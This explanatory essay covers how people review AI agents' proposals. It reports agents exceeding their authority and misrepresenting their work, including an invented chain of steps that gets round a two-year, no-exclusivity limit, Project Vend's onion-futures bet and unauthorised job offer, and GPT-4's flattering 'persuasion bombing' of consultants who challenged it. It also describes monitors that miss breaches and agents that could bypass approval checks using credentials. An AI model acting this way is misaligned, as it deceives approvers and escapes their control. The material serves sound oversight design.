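A reviewer can open the source and still miss a mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,784 US residents recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as a company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020. The participant had to accept the figure or flag it as wrong.

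There was no real AI. The researchers wrote the figures themselves and copied the kinds of mistake that language models had made in earlier work. They varied three things at random:

- The AI's figures for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants who flagged a figure either had to type in the correct one or could simply move on.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

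The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. How often participants caught a mistake depended heavily on its type.

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share of cases caught |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| A real number from the table, but for the wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% |
| A number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

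These miss rates are high given that the source was on the same screen as the claim and a short version of the definitions appeared at the bottom. Only 21% of participants correctly judged one figure that was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two accepted ways of counting emissions from electricity.

The packaging proposal could contain a mistake like those that only 31% caught. Suppose the company compares suppliers' prices with delivery included, but the agent uses a price without it. The number matches the supplier's quotation, so a reviewer who compares only the digits will accept it. Okafor needs to check what each figure measures, so he should know the company's definitions before he starts.

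**Having to supply the correct figure** made participants flag fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for participants who only had to flag. That small advantage disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The paper's abstract mentions that participants accepted more wrong figures but not that they rejected fewer correct ones, which makes the requirement sound worse than it was.

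A purchasing department probably loses more by missing a wrong price than by querying a correct one. If so, Okafor should be able to flag a figure with one click and leave the correction to someone else. Beck and colleagues suggest the same division for their own task, with one group judging the figures and another correcting them.

**Attitudes to AI** predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more of the wrong figures. The sceptics rejected more of the right ones, but were still more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. The sceptics' advantage also depends on how common mistakes are. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong,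 and if only one in 40 had been, false alarms would have lowered the sceptics' accuracy much more.

Neither early impressions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. Participants who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were no better at finding later mistakes. This doesn't contradict the research on habituation, because ten tables are too few to show what happens after months of approvals. The bonus may have been too small, or too hard to win because only one participant in ten received it. It's also possible that participants were already trying their best but didn't understand the definitions.

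Review time was a poor guide to quality, so a manager could not use it to identify careless reviewers. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or incorrectly. The evidence on speed is mixed, though, because some of the statistical models linked a longer total time with higher accuracy.

The experiment shows that people can accept a wrong number even with the right table in view. It had no group working without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people worse at reading the tables. The participants also weren't accountants or environmental specialists, who would probably do better on the definitions.

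### Why people skip checks

Checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that people weigh that effort against the benefit of being right. Marking the AI's route on the maze reliably reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), not in the medium ones (25 by 25).

The format of the explanation mattered as much as its content. Participants who got the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the marked route, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The directions were complete and accurate, but following them square by square was too much work.

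The researchers then made the mistakes very obvious by turning the rest of the path blue when the AI's route went through a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer, but it had only 15 people and the researchers called this part of the work exploratory. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze answer also helped, but the bonus in the emissions experiment did not. Pay may have helped in the mazes because every correct answer earned money and participants could see how to solve them.

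Okafor faces this trade-off for each of the proposal's 40 figures. If he needs five minutes to find each one in a long document, checking them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the agent's link opens the right page with the passage highlighted, and each check takes 20 seconds, he can finish in under 14 minutes. (Both times per check are invented.) He may also check less than the company would like, because he spends his own time on checks while the company bears most of the loss from a bad contract.

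*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it, show contradictions instead of smoothing them over, and keep the cost of checking low. Besides a table that compares the three quotations on the same terms, these features would help in the packaging proposal:

- a link to the exact page and line, with the passage highlighted in the full document;
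- the calculation behind each total, so that Okafor can see what it includes;
- a note beside any claim that another document in the file contradicts.

A highlighted passage in the full document is better than a short excerpt, because an agent can choose an excerpt that leaves out an important condition. For example, an excerpt might include "Orders ship within five days" but omit the words that follow, "except between October and January".

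The maze results probably overstate what good formatting can do. A wrong route always crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. A false claim in a proposal may have no visible flaw, and the emissions experiment shows that people can miss mistakes even with the source in front of them. Convenient links make the first two checks on a source much easier. They help less with judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and they don't help with evidence that isn't in the file.

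### What a sample of ten claims can find

If Okafor has time to check only 10 of the 40 claims, he could choose them at random. If only one claim is wrong, his sample has a 25% chance of including it.

With four wrong claims, it is easiest to start with the chance of missing them all. The 30 unchecked claims would have to include all four. The chance that they include the first wrong claim is 30/40. If they do, 29 unchecked places remain among the 39 other claims, so the chance for the next one is 29/39, and so on:

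30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong claim is therefore about 70%. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| Claims checked | If one claim is wrong | If two are wrong | If four are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 24% | 43% |
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 30 | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |

Checking a random sample of claims can reveal a careless proposal, but it is a poor way to find a single mistake. If only one of the 40 claims were wrong, Okafor would have to check 36 to have a 90% chance of finding it. Ten clean checks also offer limited reassurance, since a proposal with four wrong claims would pass that test 30% of the time.

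These figures assume that Okafor recognises every mistake he looks at. If he caught only 31% of them, as participants in the emissions experiment did when a number did not fit the definitions, his chance of finding at least one of four wrong claims would fall from 70% to about 28%. If he caught 77%, as participants did when a figure came from the wrong year or category, it would be about 59%.

The sample has to be random. If Okafor checks the first ten claims, or the ten with the most convenient links, he learns little about the rest. Software can pick the claims, and the agent should not know in advance which ones he will check.

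One wrong claim in a sample of ten suggests about four in the whole proposal, though the true number could easily be lower or higher. So Okafor would do better to send the proposal back for a full check than to correct the one mistake and sign.

### The claims that carry the decision

If Okafor picks claims to check at random, he is as likely to check the supplier's founding year as its price. For a decision about one contract, he should start with the claims that could change his answer.

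Suppose the recommended supplier's price is $400,000 for two years and the next-best offer is $455,000. If the agent left $60,000 of delivery charges out of the cheaper offer, the real price is $460,000 and the ranking reverses. If it got the founding year wrong, nothing changes. Six claims might carry this decision:

- the recommended supplier's price;
- the next-best supplier's price;
- the number of boxes that both prices assume;
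- the delivery charges;
- the recommended supplier's record of on-time delivery;
- the notice period for leaving the contract.

Okafor can ask how wrong a number would have to be to change his decision. The recommended supplier's price would have to rise by almost 14% to match the next-best offer, so a small rounding error doesn't matter. He can also ask whether he would still sign without a particular source. If he would sign without the trade association's survey, he can check it later.

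If he has time for ten checks, he could check all six of these claims and four of the other 34, chosen at random. He would then be certain to check any of the six that was wrong, whereas a purely random sample of ten would include a given claim only 25% of the time. But his chance of checking any given one of the other 34 claims would fall from 25% to about 12%.

That is usually a good trade-off, because mistakes in the other 34 are less likely to cost the company money. The four random checks are still worthwhile, since Okafor may have misjudged which claims matter. They also give the company some evidence of the agent's general accuracy, which it can combine across many proposals. Okafor should choose the six himself, because an agent that misunderstood the decision could also misjudge which claims the decision depends on.

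Neither method checks for what the agent left out. In the packaging case, it might be better to replace one of the ten checks with a call to a former customer.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for enforcing the conditions attached to welfare payments. The contract was worth A$440,000. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist.

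Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem and, according to Fortune (2025), alerted the media. He knew the field. Accounting Times reports that he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his own colleagues. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references, which appears in documents that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released:

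- Two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford did not exist, as she confirmed. Deloitte had cited one of them on five different pages.
- An article by Carolyn Adams in a law journal also appeared not to exist.
- An article by Terry Carney was real but had a different title. Deloitte had used it to justify principles for designing the computer system, while the journalist pointed out that it argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

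The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. A library catalogue search would have exposed the missing books in minutes, but someone had to read Carney's article to find the problem with it, and open the judgment to find the invented quotation.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff had used AI tools to shorten an existing summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They regarded both jobs as preparation for publishing. For the citations, they had given the AI their full list of sources. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

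Reviewers may give formatting less attention than the analysis because it looks like clerical work. But late formatting changes could introduce errors into a draft whose references were accurate. In the packaging case, Okafor should therefore check the version he will approve, and recheck the important claims if the agent reformats the proposal afterward.

Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. In a letter dated 8 September, the employment department replied that nobody had told it about the role of generative AI. It had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but not for citations. It asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of the contract, A$97,587.11.

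Deloitte repaid that amount, about 22% of the contract's value. The figure came out at a Senate hearing in October, according to a press release from the Greens (2025), a political party whose senators questioned officials there. The Department of Finance also said at the hearing it had learned of the errors from the media.

Deloitte's corrected report appeared on 3 October. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of non-existent references and footnotes. Deloitte said the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations.

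That may be true, since much of the review analyzed computer code rather than legal scholarship. But if the recommendations were just as sound without those references, the references had only made the report look better supported than it was. The department took a harsher view, writing that the errors risked undermining the "substance and credibility" of the analysis and recommendations.

Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a full review before the release of the corrected *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). That version needed further corrections, and a new one replaced it on 3 February 2026.

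## Checking the agent's steps and the effects of approval

The contract could break the company's instructions even if every source in the packaging proposal checks out. The document Okafor has to approve may not show the breach, because the breach can depend on something the agent did earlier.

### How permitted steps add up to a forbidden contract

Suppose the packaging agent, with its limits of two years and no exclusivity, proceeds like this (the details are invented):

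1. It proposes a one-year trial order with one supplier for $200,000, and Okafor approves it.
2. A week later, it enters a forecast in the purchasing system: the company will need 500,000 boxes a year.
3. It negotiates a lower price for a longer contract, in return for a minimum purchase of 500,000 boxes a year.
4. It asks Okafor to approve a two-year contract for $400,000, starting when the trial order ends.

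Together, the trial order and the contract are in effect the three-year exclusive deal for $600,000 that the instructions ruled out. They tie the company to one supplier for three years, even though the final request is for two years and doesn't contain the word "exclusive". The minimum purchase equals everything the company expects to need, which leaves no room for a second supplier during the contract.

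Dana Ruiz, who set the limits, might reasonably say that the two-year maximum applies to each contract separately. But she and Okafor can discuss this only if someone compares the trial order with the contract.

Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. A cumulative violation is visible only when the reviewer connects the request with earlier steps. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file.

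A broad instruction does not authorise everything that might help to carry it out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites research that treats an agent's authority as limited in scope, open to audit and revocable. An approver also cannot rely on the agent to report that it has exceeded its authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collects user complaints, including complaints about agents that exceeded their authority and about agents that misrepresented what they had done.

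### Four screens for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues' experiment compared the short prompt and the fuller display with two other approval screens. It collected 960 decisions from 20 volunteers per screen. The first three screens showed progressively more information. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, showed the same facts as the third in a different arrangement.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
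|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, plus the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger: the same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

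The Ledger screen shows the user's instruction word for word at the top. Below it, the screen shows the file's history beside the exact transfer the agent wants to make. A statement just above the decision buttons connects the two. In the auditor example, the reviewer reads there that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement links to the supporting log entries but does not label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the transfer with the instruction.

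Participants gave 37 fewer unsafe approvals with the Ledger than with the short description. Adding information accounts for 27 of these and the final rearrangement for 10. After adjusting for the type of task, its length, the order of the trials and differences between people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the rearrangement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The rearrangement may therefore have prevented a good share of the remaining mistakes or made no difference.

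The interval is wide because there were only 20 people per screen, and 12 decisions by one careless person are not 12 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

The rearrangement saved a little time, about five seconds per decision, though the interval only just excludes zero. The evidence for better comprehension is weaker, and the rise could be due to chance. On a standard workload questionnaire, the Ledger scored almost the same as the log (43.0 against 44.3), and both were much more demanding than the short description (27.3). People still had to read the evidence, even if the screen connected some of it for them.

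The fall in approvals of sound requests is a drawback, though an uncertain one. Between the log and the Ledger, approvals fell by two requests out of 120, but the adjusted interval includes a fall of up to 10.9 percentage points.

The Ledger did no better than the log on breaches that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 with each. These numbers are small, but the packaging contract is such a breach. Hossain and colleagues suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases. For Okafor, this could be a line of arithmetic such as "one-year trial order + two-year contract = three years; limit: two years".

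### When the statement of the effect is wrong

The user study assumed that the Ledger's statements were correct. In a company, software would have to work out the combined effect, and Okafor might rely on the software's statement instead of reading the log.

Hossain and colleagues therefore built a monitor to produce the statements and tested it separately. The monitor records the agent's actions without using the agent's account of them, and tracks where each file came from. If the agent builds a report from three documents, the report inherits the history of all three. This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may not have copied anything sensitive from them.

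The researchers gave the monitor 120 cases in which the next action would break the user's instructions. It flagged 107, missed 7 and reported that it had too little evidence in the other 6. It caught 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. It caught only 16 of those 80 without its memory of earlier steps, and 51 when part of the record was missing.

A missed breach could do more harm with the Ledger than with a plain log, because a confident statement gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong statements. Contracts would also be harder to monitor than files. The monitor can record that one file came from another, but to recognise that a minimum purchase amounts to exclusivity, it would have to compare the clause with a demand forecast.

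The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs designed to test it, blocking everything it flagged or could not assess cut the number of runs with completed breaches from 52 to 6 for one AI model and from 58 to 7 for another. Out of 120 legitimate runs, the number completed fell from 104 to 100 for the first model and from 110 to 106 for the second. The packaging company could divide the work in the same way. Software could add up the length of all contracts with one supplier and block anything over two years in total, while unclear cases go to Okafor with a note of what is missing.

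### What people missed in action logs

Okafor could in principle find the trial order and the demand forecast in the action log, the record of the steps an agent took before submitting its proposal. But several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped or gave up on an agent's displayed reasoning because it took too long or contained too much information.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this problem by Microsoft Research and a University of Washington researcher. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser. Its log contains its plan, every action, screenshots, and summaries of groups of actions.

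In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could correct the agent. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes also went wrong, as did ten of twelve attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money.

Many of the mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

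The estimated ticket price is like a delivery charge that the packaging agent could not find and filled in itself. The log entry for the step might read "compared total prices" in either case.

In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were right. The researchers replaced the long log with three shorter displays, though participants could still open the full log.

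- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The written account explained the answer briefly, with links to screenshots.
- The specification listed what a right answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
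| Written account | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but the comparison is weak. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The percentages for wrong answers also come from small counts (9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23). People spent longer with the specification and opened the full log more often, and this extra checking may explain some of its advantage.

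The third study combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement opened the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard log. Half the answers were wrong.

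People who caught a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the standard log, but this difference is uncertain because its 95% interval includes zero. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They were slightly more accurate with the new display only because they rejected two fewer right answers, so it was no improvement for an approver trying to stop bad contracts.

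When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. The interval for this difference barely excludes zero. If the difference is real, people using the new display had less reason to ask for help with the wrong answers they accepted.

The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's log, and where the log wrongly showed a requirement as met, they ticked it. The screen therefore repeated some of the agent's mistakes, but the ticks looked like independent confirmation. Hossain and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem because it records actions directly.

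### Why a sensible process looks like a right answer

In the second Microsoft study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Participants who saw the flowchart, which focused most on the process, did worst when the agent's answer was wrong.

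This way of judging often works with people, because a colleague who can describe a careful supplier comparison has usually made one. But a language model can write a sensible plan and then make a mistake while carrying it out, and a summary of its steps may look the same whether or not it made the mistake. For example, a reader can't tell from a flowchart box labelled "find ticket prices" that the agent guessed one of the prices.

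A log that looks reasonable may be only weak evidence that a proposal is sound. In an invented example, 80 of 100 proposals are sound and 20 are defective. The log looks reasonable for 76 of the sound proposals and 16 of the defective ones, so about 17% of the 92 proposals with reasonable logs are defective. Reading the whole log and finding it reasonable therefore lowers Okafor's estimate of the chance of a defect only from 20% to 17%, which is a poor reason to sign. Four of the eight proposals with odd-looking logs are defective, so an odd log is a good reason to investigate.

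Removing the process altogether caused problems too. Some participants found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a criterion, and some felt lost when the specification separated the facts from the order of events. Okafor will probably get more from the log by starting with a question, such as "Where did this delivery charge come from?", than by reading it from beginning to end.

The approver should also ask about what matters to the decision. In the third study, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

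### Does approving a plan in advance help?

Okafor could also approve the agent's plan before it contacts any suppliers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers. They found that the developers did some of their oversight in advance, by setting controls and planning with the agent. The developers also watched the agent work and reviewed the results.

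The evidence that checking an agent's steps improves results is mixed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people recruited online six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and setting an alarm. For each task, an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

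Three of the six plans started with flaws. In the currency task, the plan put the user's two transactions in one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step. Letting participants edit the plan raised the share who got the right result from zero to between 10% and 13%, but most still missed the problem or failed to fix it.

The other three plans were already perfect, and editing lowered their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, 89% to 95% of results were correct without editing, compared with 75% to 82% with it.

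Participants were poor at telling which plans needed changes. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate overall. He and colleagues think the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right, much as a reasonable process did in the Microsoft studies.

Even with a perfect plan, about a third of attempts ended in a wrong result, mostly because the agent entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. In the travel task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting people check each action raised the share of correct results from about 5% to 22%. He and colleagues conclude that checking actions helps more consistently than editing plans, although neither made a significant difference across the six tasks as a whole.

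GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, and the rule of one action per step caused errors that a purchasing agent might never make, so the experiment is better evidence about how people read plausible plans than about how often plans fail.

A later study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found more benefit from planning. In it, 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people did not become similarly better at stopping those actions once they were visible. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement.

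Both studies suggest that approving a plan and approving a result are different safeguards. Okafor could approve a plan in which the agent compares three suppliers on the same volume, with delivery included, and places no other orders with the winner. This could prevent the trial order from turning a two-year contract into a three-year commitment. He would still have to approve the contract itself, because the plan can't show whether the agent followed it. How often the agent should stop between the two approvals depends on how hard its work would be to redo.

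### What the approval screen should show

The studies support five items for the screen. For the packaging contract, the invented details could look like this:

| Item | What Okafor sees |
|---|---|
| Original instruction, word for word | "Find a packaging supplier. Two years at most. No exclusivity." |
| Exact terms | Two years from the end of the trial order; $400,000; at least 500,000 boxes a year; 90 days' notice |
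| Combined effect | Three years with this supplier, counting the trial order; the minimum purchase equals the company's whole forecast need |
| Agent's assumptions | Demand stays at 500,000 boxes a year; delivery charges do not rise |
| Gaps in the record | The agent found no delivery data for last winter; no lawyer has read the minimum-purchase clause |

**The instruction** has to be copied word for word. If the agent summarised it as "secure a reliable packaging supplier on good terms", the summary would leave out both limits and the contract would look like a success. *Babysitting AI Agents* similarly recommends organising oversight around the user's "mandate", meaning how the user expects the agent to do the task.

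**The exact terms** should come from the contract the company will sign, not from the agent's description of it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, there were 14 fewer unsafe approvals out of 120 with the exact details of the action added, and another 13 fewer with the instruction and the log added as well. These additions therefore have better support than the rearrangement that followed.

**The combined effect** should link to the trial order and the forecast so that Okafor can check it. The Ledger left out any verdict on whether a request broke the rules, partly to keep the comparison with the log fair, so the study can't show whether a warning would help. A warning seems sensible for the number of years, but a plain description is safer for exclusivity.

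**The list of assumptions** should start with those that could change the decision. Participants in the Microsoft studies valued seeing the agent's assumptions, and one suggested ranking them by importance. An empty list should not reassure Okafor, because the agent may have assumed things without listing them. Two participants in the third study were suspicious of short lists for this reason.

**The gaps** need their own category because finding no evidence is different from finding contrary evidence. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, whereas the other displays suggested confidence where "there really wasn't any". Hossain and colleagues' monitor also reports missing evidence separately from a violation.

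Nobody has tested a screen with all five items on professional approvers. Each item also gives approvers more to read, and the volunteers took about twice as long with the Ledger as with the short description. A screen for a $400 tape order may need only the instruction and the exact terms.

A screen alone can't stop an agent from acting. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, oversight also needs a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint suited to the risk, an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action. That power depends on what the software does after Okafor clicks "approve".

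### Why changed terms must cancel an approval

Suppose Okafor approves a packaging contract that the company can cancel with 90 days' notice. The supplier then asks for 12 months, and the agent accepts because the price stays the same. At about $16,700 a month, a bad choice would now commit the company to about $200,000 instead of $50,000. Okafor agreed to that price when the risk was smaller. If his approval were taken to cover any version of the contract, the company would sign terms that nobody had approved.

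Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe software that prevents this. They point out that a log entry saying "Alice approved" does not identify which document she approved or which rules applied. Their design attaches the approval to an exact version, using a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different code. Applied to the packaging contract, it would work like this:

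1. When the request begins, the software fixes the version of the company's approval rules that applies to it.
2. When Okafor approves, the software stores his decision with the fingerprint of the contract and a copy of the evidence he saw.
3. The agent cannot sign. Only a separate program has the credentials to do that.
4. Just before signing, that program compares the contract with the stored fingerprint and confirms that the required approval took place under the right rules.
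5. If anything doesn't match, the program refuses to sign.

If Okafor changes a clause himself, the software records the original, his change and the result, and the program signs only the result. The company can reuse an old approval for a new request only if the rules have not changed, the relevant content matches after a standard clean-up, and the approver's authority is still valid.

The design works only if the agent has no other way to sign. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents often run with access to the user's credentials, so they could bypass the check. A purchasing agent that can use the company's email account to accept offers could bypass it too.

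The researchers tested the design on 271,035 recorded cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. The test showed that software could build the necessary records, but it did not include a live approval system or measure whether people made better decisions. The design can ensure that the contract the company signs is the one Okafor approved, but it does not prevent him from approving a bad one.

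Cancelling approvals also creates more requests, which could wear approvers down. To save them time, the software could highlight what has changed since the last version. It should also recalculate the combined effect, because a small edit can change it a lot. For example, raising the minimum purchase from 400,000 boxes to 500,000 changes one digit but leaves no room for a second supplier.

### Project Vend's onion contract

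Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) provides real examples of unsound proposals that seemed sensible. Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, and the shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The second phase used newer models and added an AI manager named Seymour Cash.

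An employee asked Claudius about buying a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, a total of $260. The employee would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was higher than $0.65, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if it was lower, the employee would pay the shop.

At a January price of $0.80, for example, the shop would owe $60, and at $0.50 it would receive $60. The shop would never buy or deliver an onion. The combined effect was a bet on onion prices, though Cash presented the deal as a model for buying in bulk. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which, according to Anthropic, bans this kind of contract. Cash then cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

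In another case, an employee reported that people were taking items without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed this out, Claudius replied that the hire would need the CEO's approval anyway.

Anthropic had withheld access to a payment system so that Claudius would have to ask a person before buying anything. That control did not cover the onion contract or the job offer, because neither required a purchase at the time.

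An approval screen would probably have stopped the job offer, since it would have shown the exact terms beside instructions that gave Claudius no power to hire. It is less clear that a screen would have stopped the onion contract, because an approver could read all its terms without knowing about the relevant 1958 law. Someone might have asked a lawyer if the screen had stated plainly that the shop would supply no onions and would only settle a price difference, or if it had noted that nobody had checked whether such a contract was legal.

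These are anecdotes from an office where employees enjoyed testing the agents' limits, so they don't indicate how often a purchasing agent would make similar proposals. In both cases, a colleague who happened to be following the conversation caught the problem. Okafor may have no such colleague, so the packaging company should send a lawyer any contract of a type that its agent has not proposed before.

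## Questioning the agent about its proposal

The onion contract at Project Vend fell through when an employee pointed out that a law prohibited it. Okafor can challenge the packaging agent in much the same way, by typing a question under the proposal and reading the reply before he decides.

Questioning a human analyst about a proposal often works, partly because an analyst who guessed a figure, such as a delivery charge, may hesitate when asked where it came from, and one who bluffs risks losing the boss's trust. An AI agent can reply within seconds whether or not it has a source, and it risks nothing by bluffing.

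The agent's replies are still useful when they lead to something Okafor can check, such as a page in a quotation or the calculation behind a total. They can also expose a contradiction. If the agent first writes that a price includes delivery and later that delivery is extra, at least one statement is wrong. But questions can't reveal facts the agent never had, such as the company's plan to drop the product. And the agent's explanation of why it preferred one supplier, like the reasons in the written proposal, may not match how it made the choice.

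### How GPT-4 responded to consultants' objections

Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied what happens when professionals question an AI's advice. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, they followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

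Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, describe what counted as an attempt to validate the output: the consultant checked a fact, exposed a flaw or pushed back. GPT-4's replies then escalated in three stages:

1. It added statistics and other information that supported its first recommendation.
2. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort and openness, but kept the recommendation.
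3. If the questions continued, it drew on a wider mix of tactics, and the exchange began to resemble a sales pitch.

The researchers sorted the tactics into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. The packaging examples in this table are invented.

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did | How it might look in the packaging case |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Apologised, then put the fault elsewhere: "it seems you did not provide any financial data" | "I have rechecked all three quotations line by line." |
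| Logic | Compared the options with precise-looking figures that favoured its first answer | A new table of twelve supplier ratios that Okafor never asked for |
| Emotion | Praised the objection: "You are correct in your assessment" | "Your question shows exactly the care this contract needs." |

The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from Skills4Good AI, which sells training in checking AI output, counts 132 validation attempts and claims that all of them led to escalation and none to a correction. Walsh writes only that the model "often" responded this way, which is the safer reading.

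The reported results describe GPT-4's replies, not whether those replies changed consultants' decisions. In Walsh's article, Randazzo says that people end up persuaded or "beaten down enough" to accept the output, but the article doesn't say how many consultants dropped a sound objection. *Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' own article on the study in MIT Sloan Management Review, says in its summary that floods of unrequested data "could" lead users to override their judgement. Chat logs alone can't show whether the replies changed a decision, because they don't show what the same consultant would have decided after a plain answer.

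The escalation has more than one possible explanation. Many prompts asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify a suggestion, so it may have been supplying the support they requested. The consultants who pushed longest may also have been those whose conversations had already gone badly. One of the researchers attributes the behaviour to a design that favours "adoption and stickiness", but nobody can tell from the logs why the model wrote what it did.

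Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, objects that GPT-4 is a model from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it had none, it was reasonable for GPT-4 to defend its choice. An earlier experiment at the same firm helps answer the second objection.

### The consultants who did worse with GPT-4

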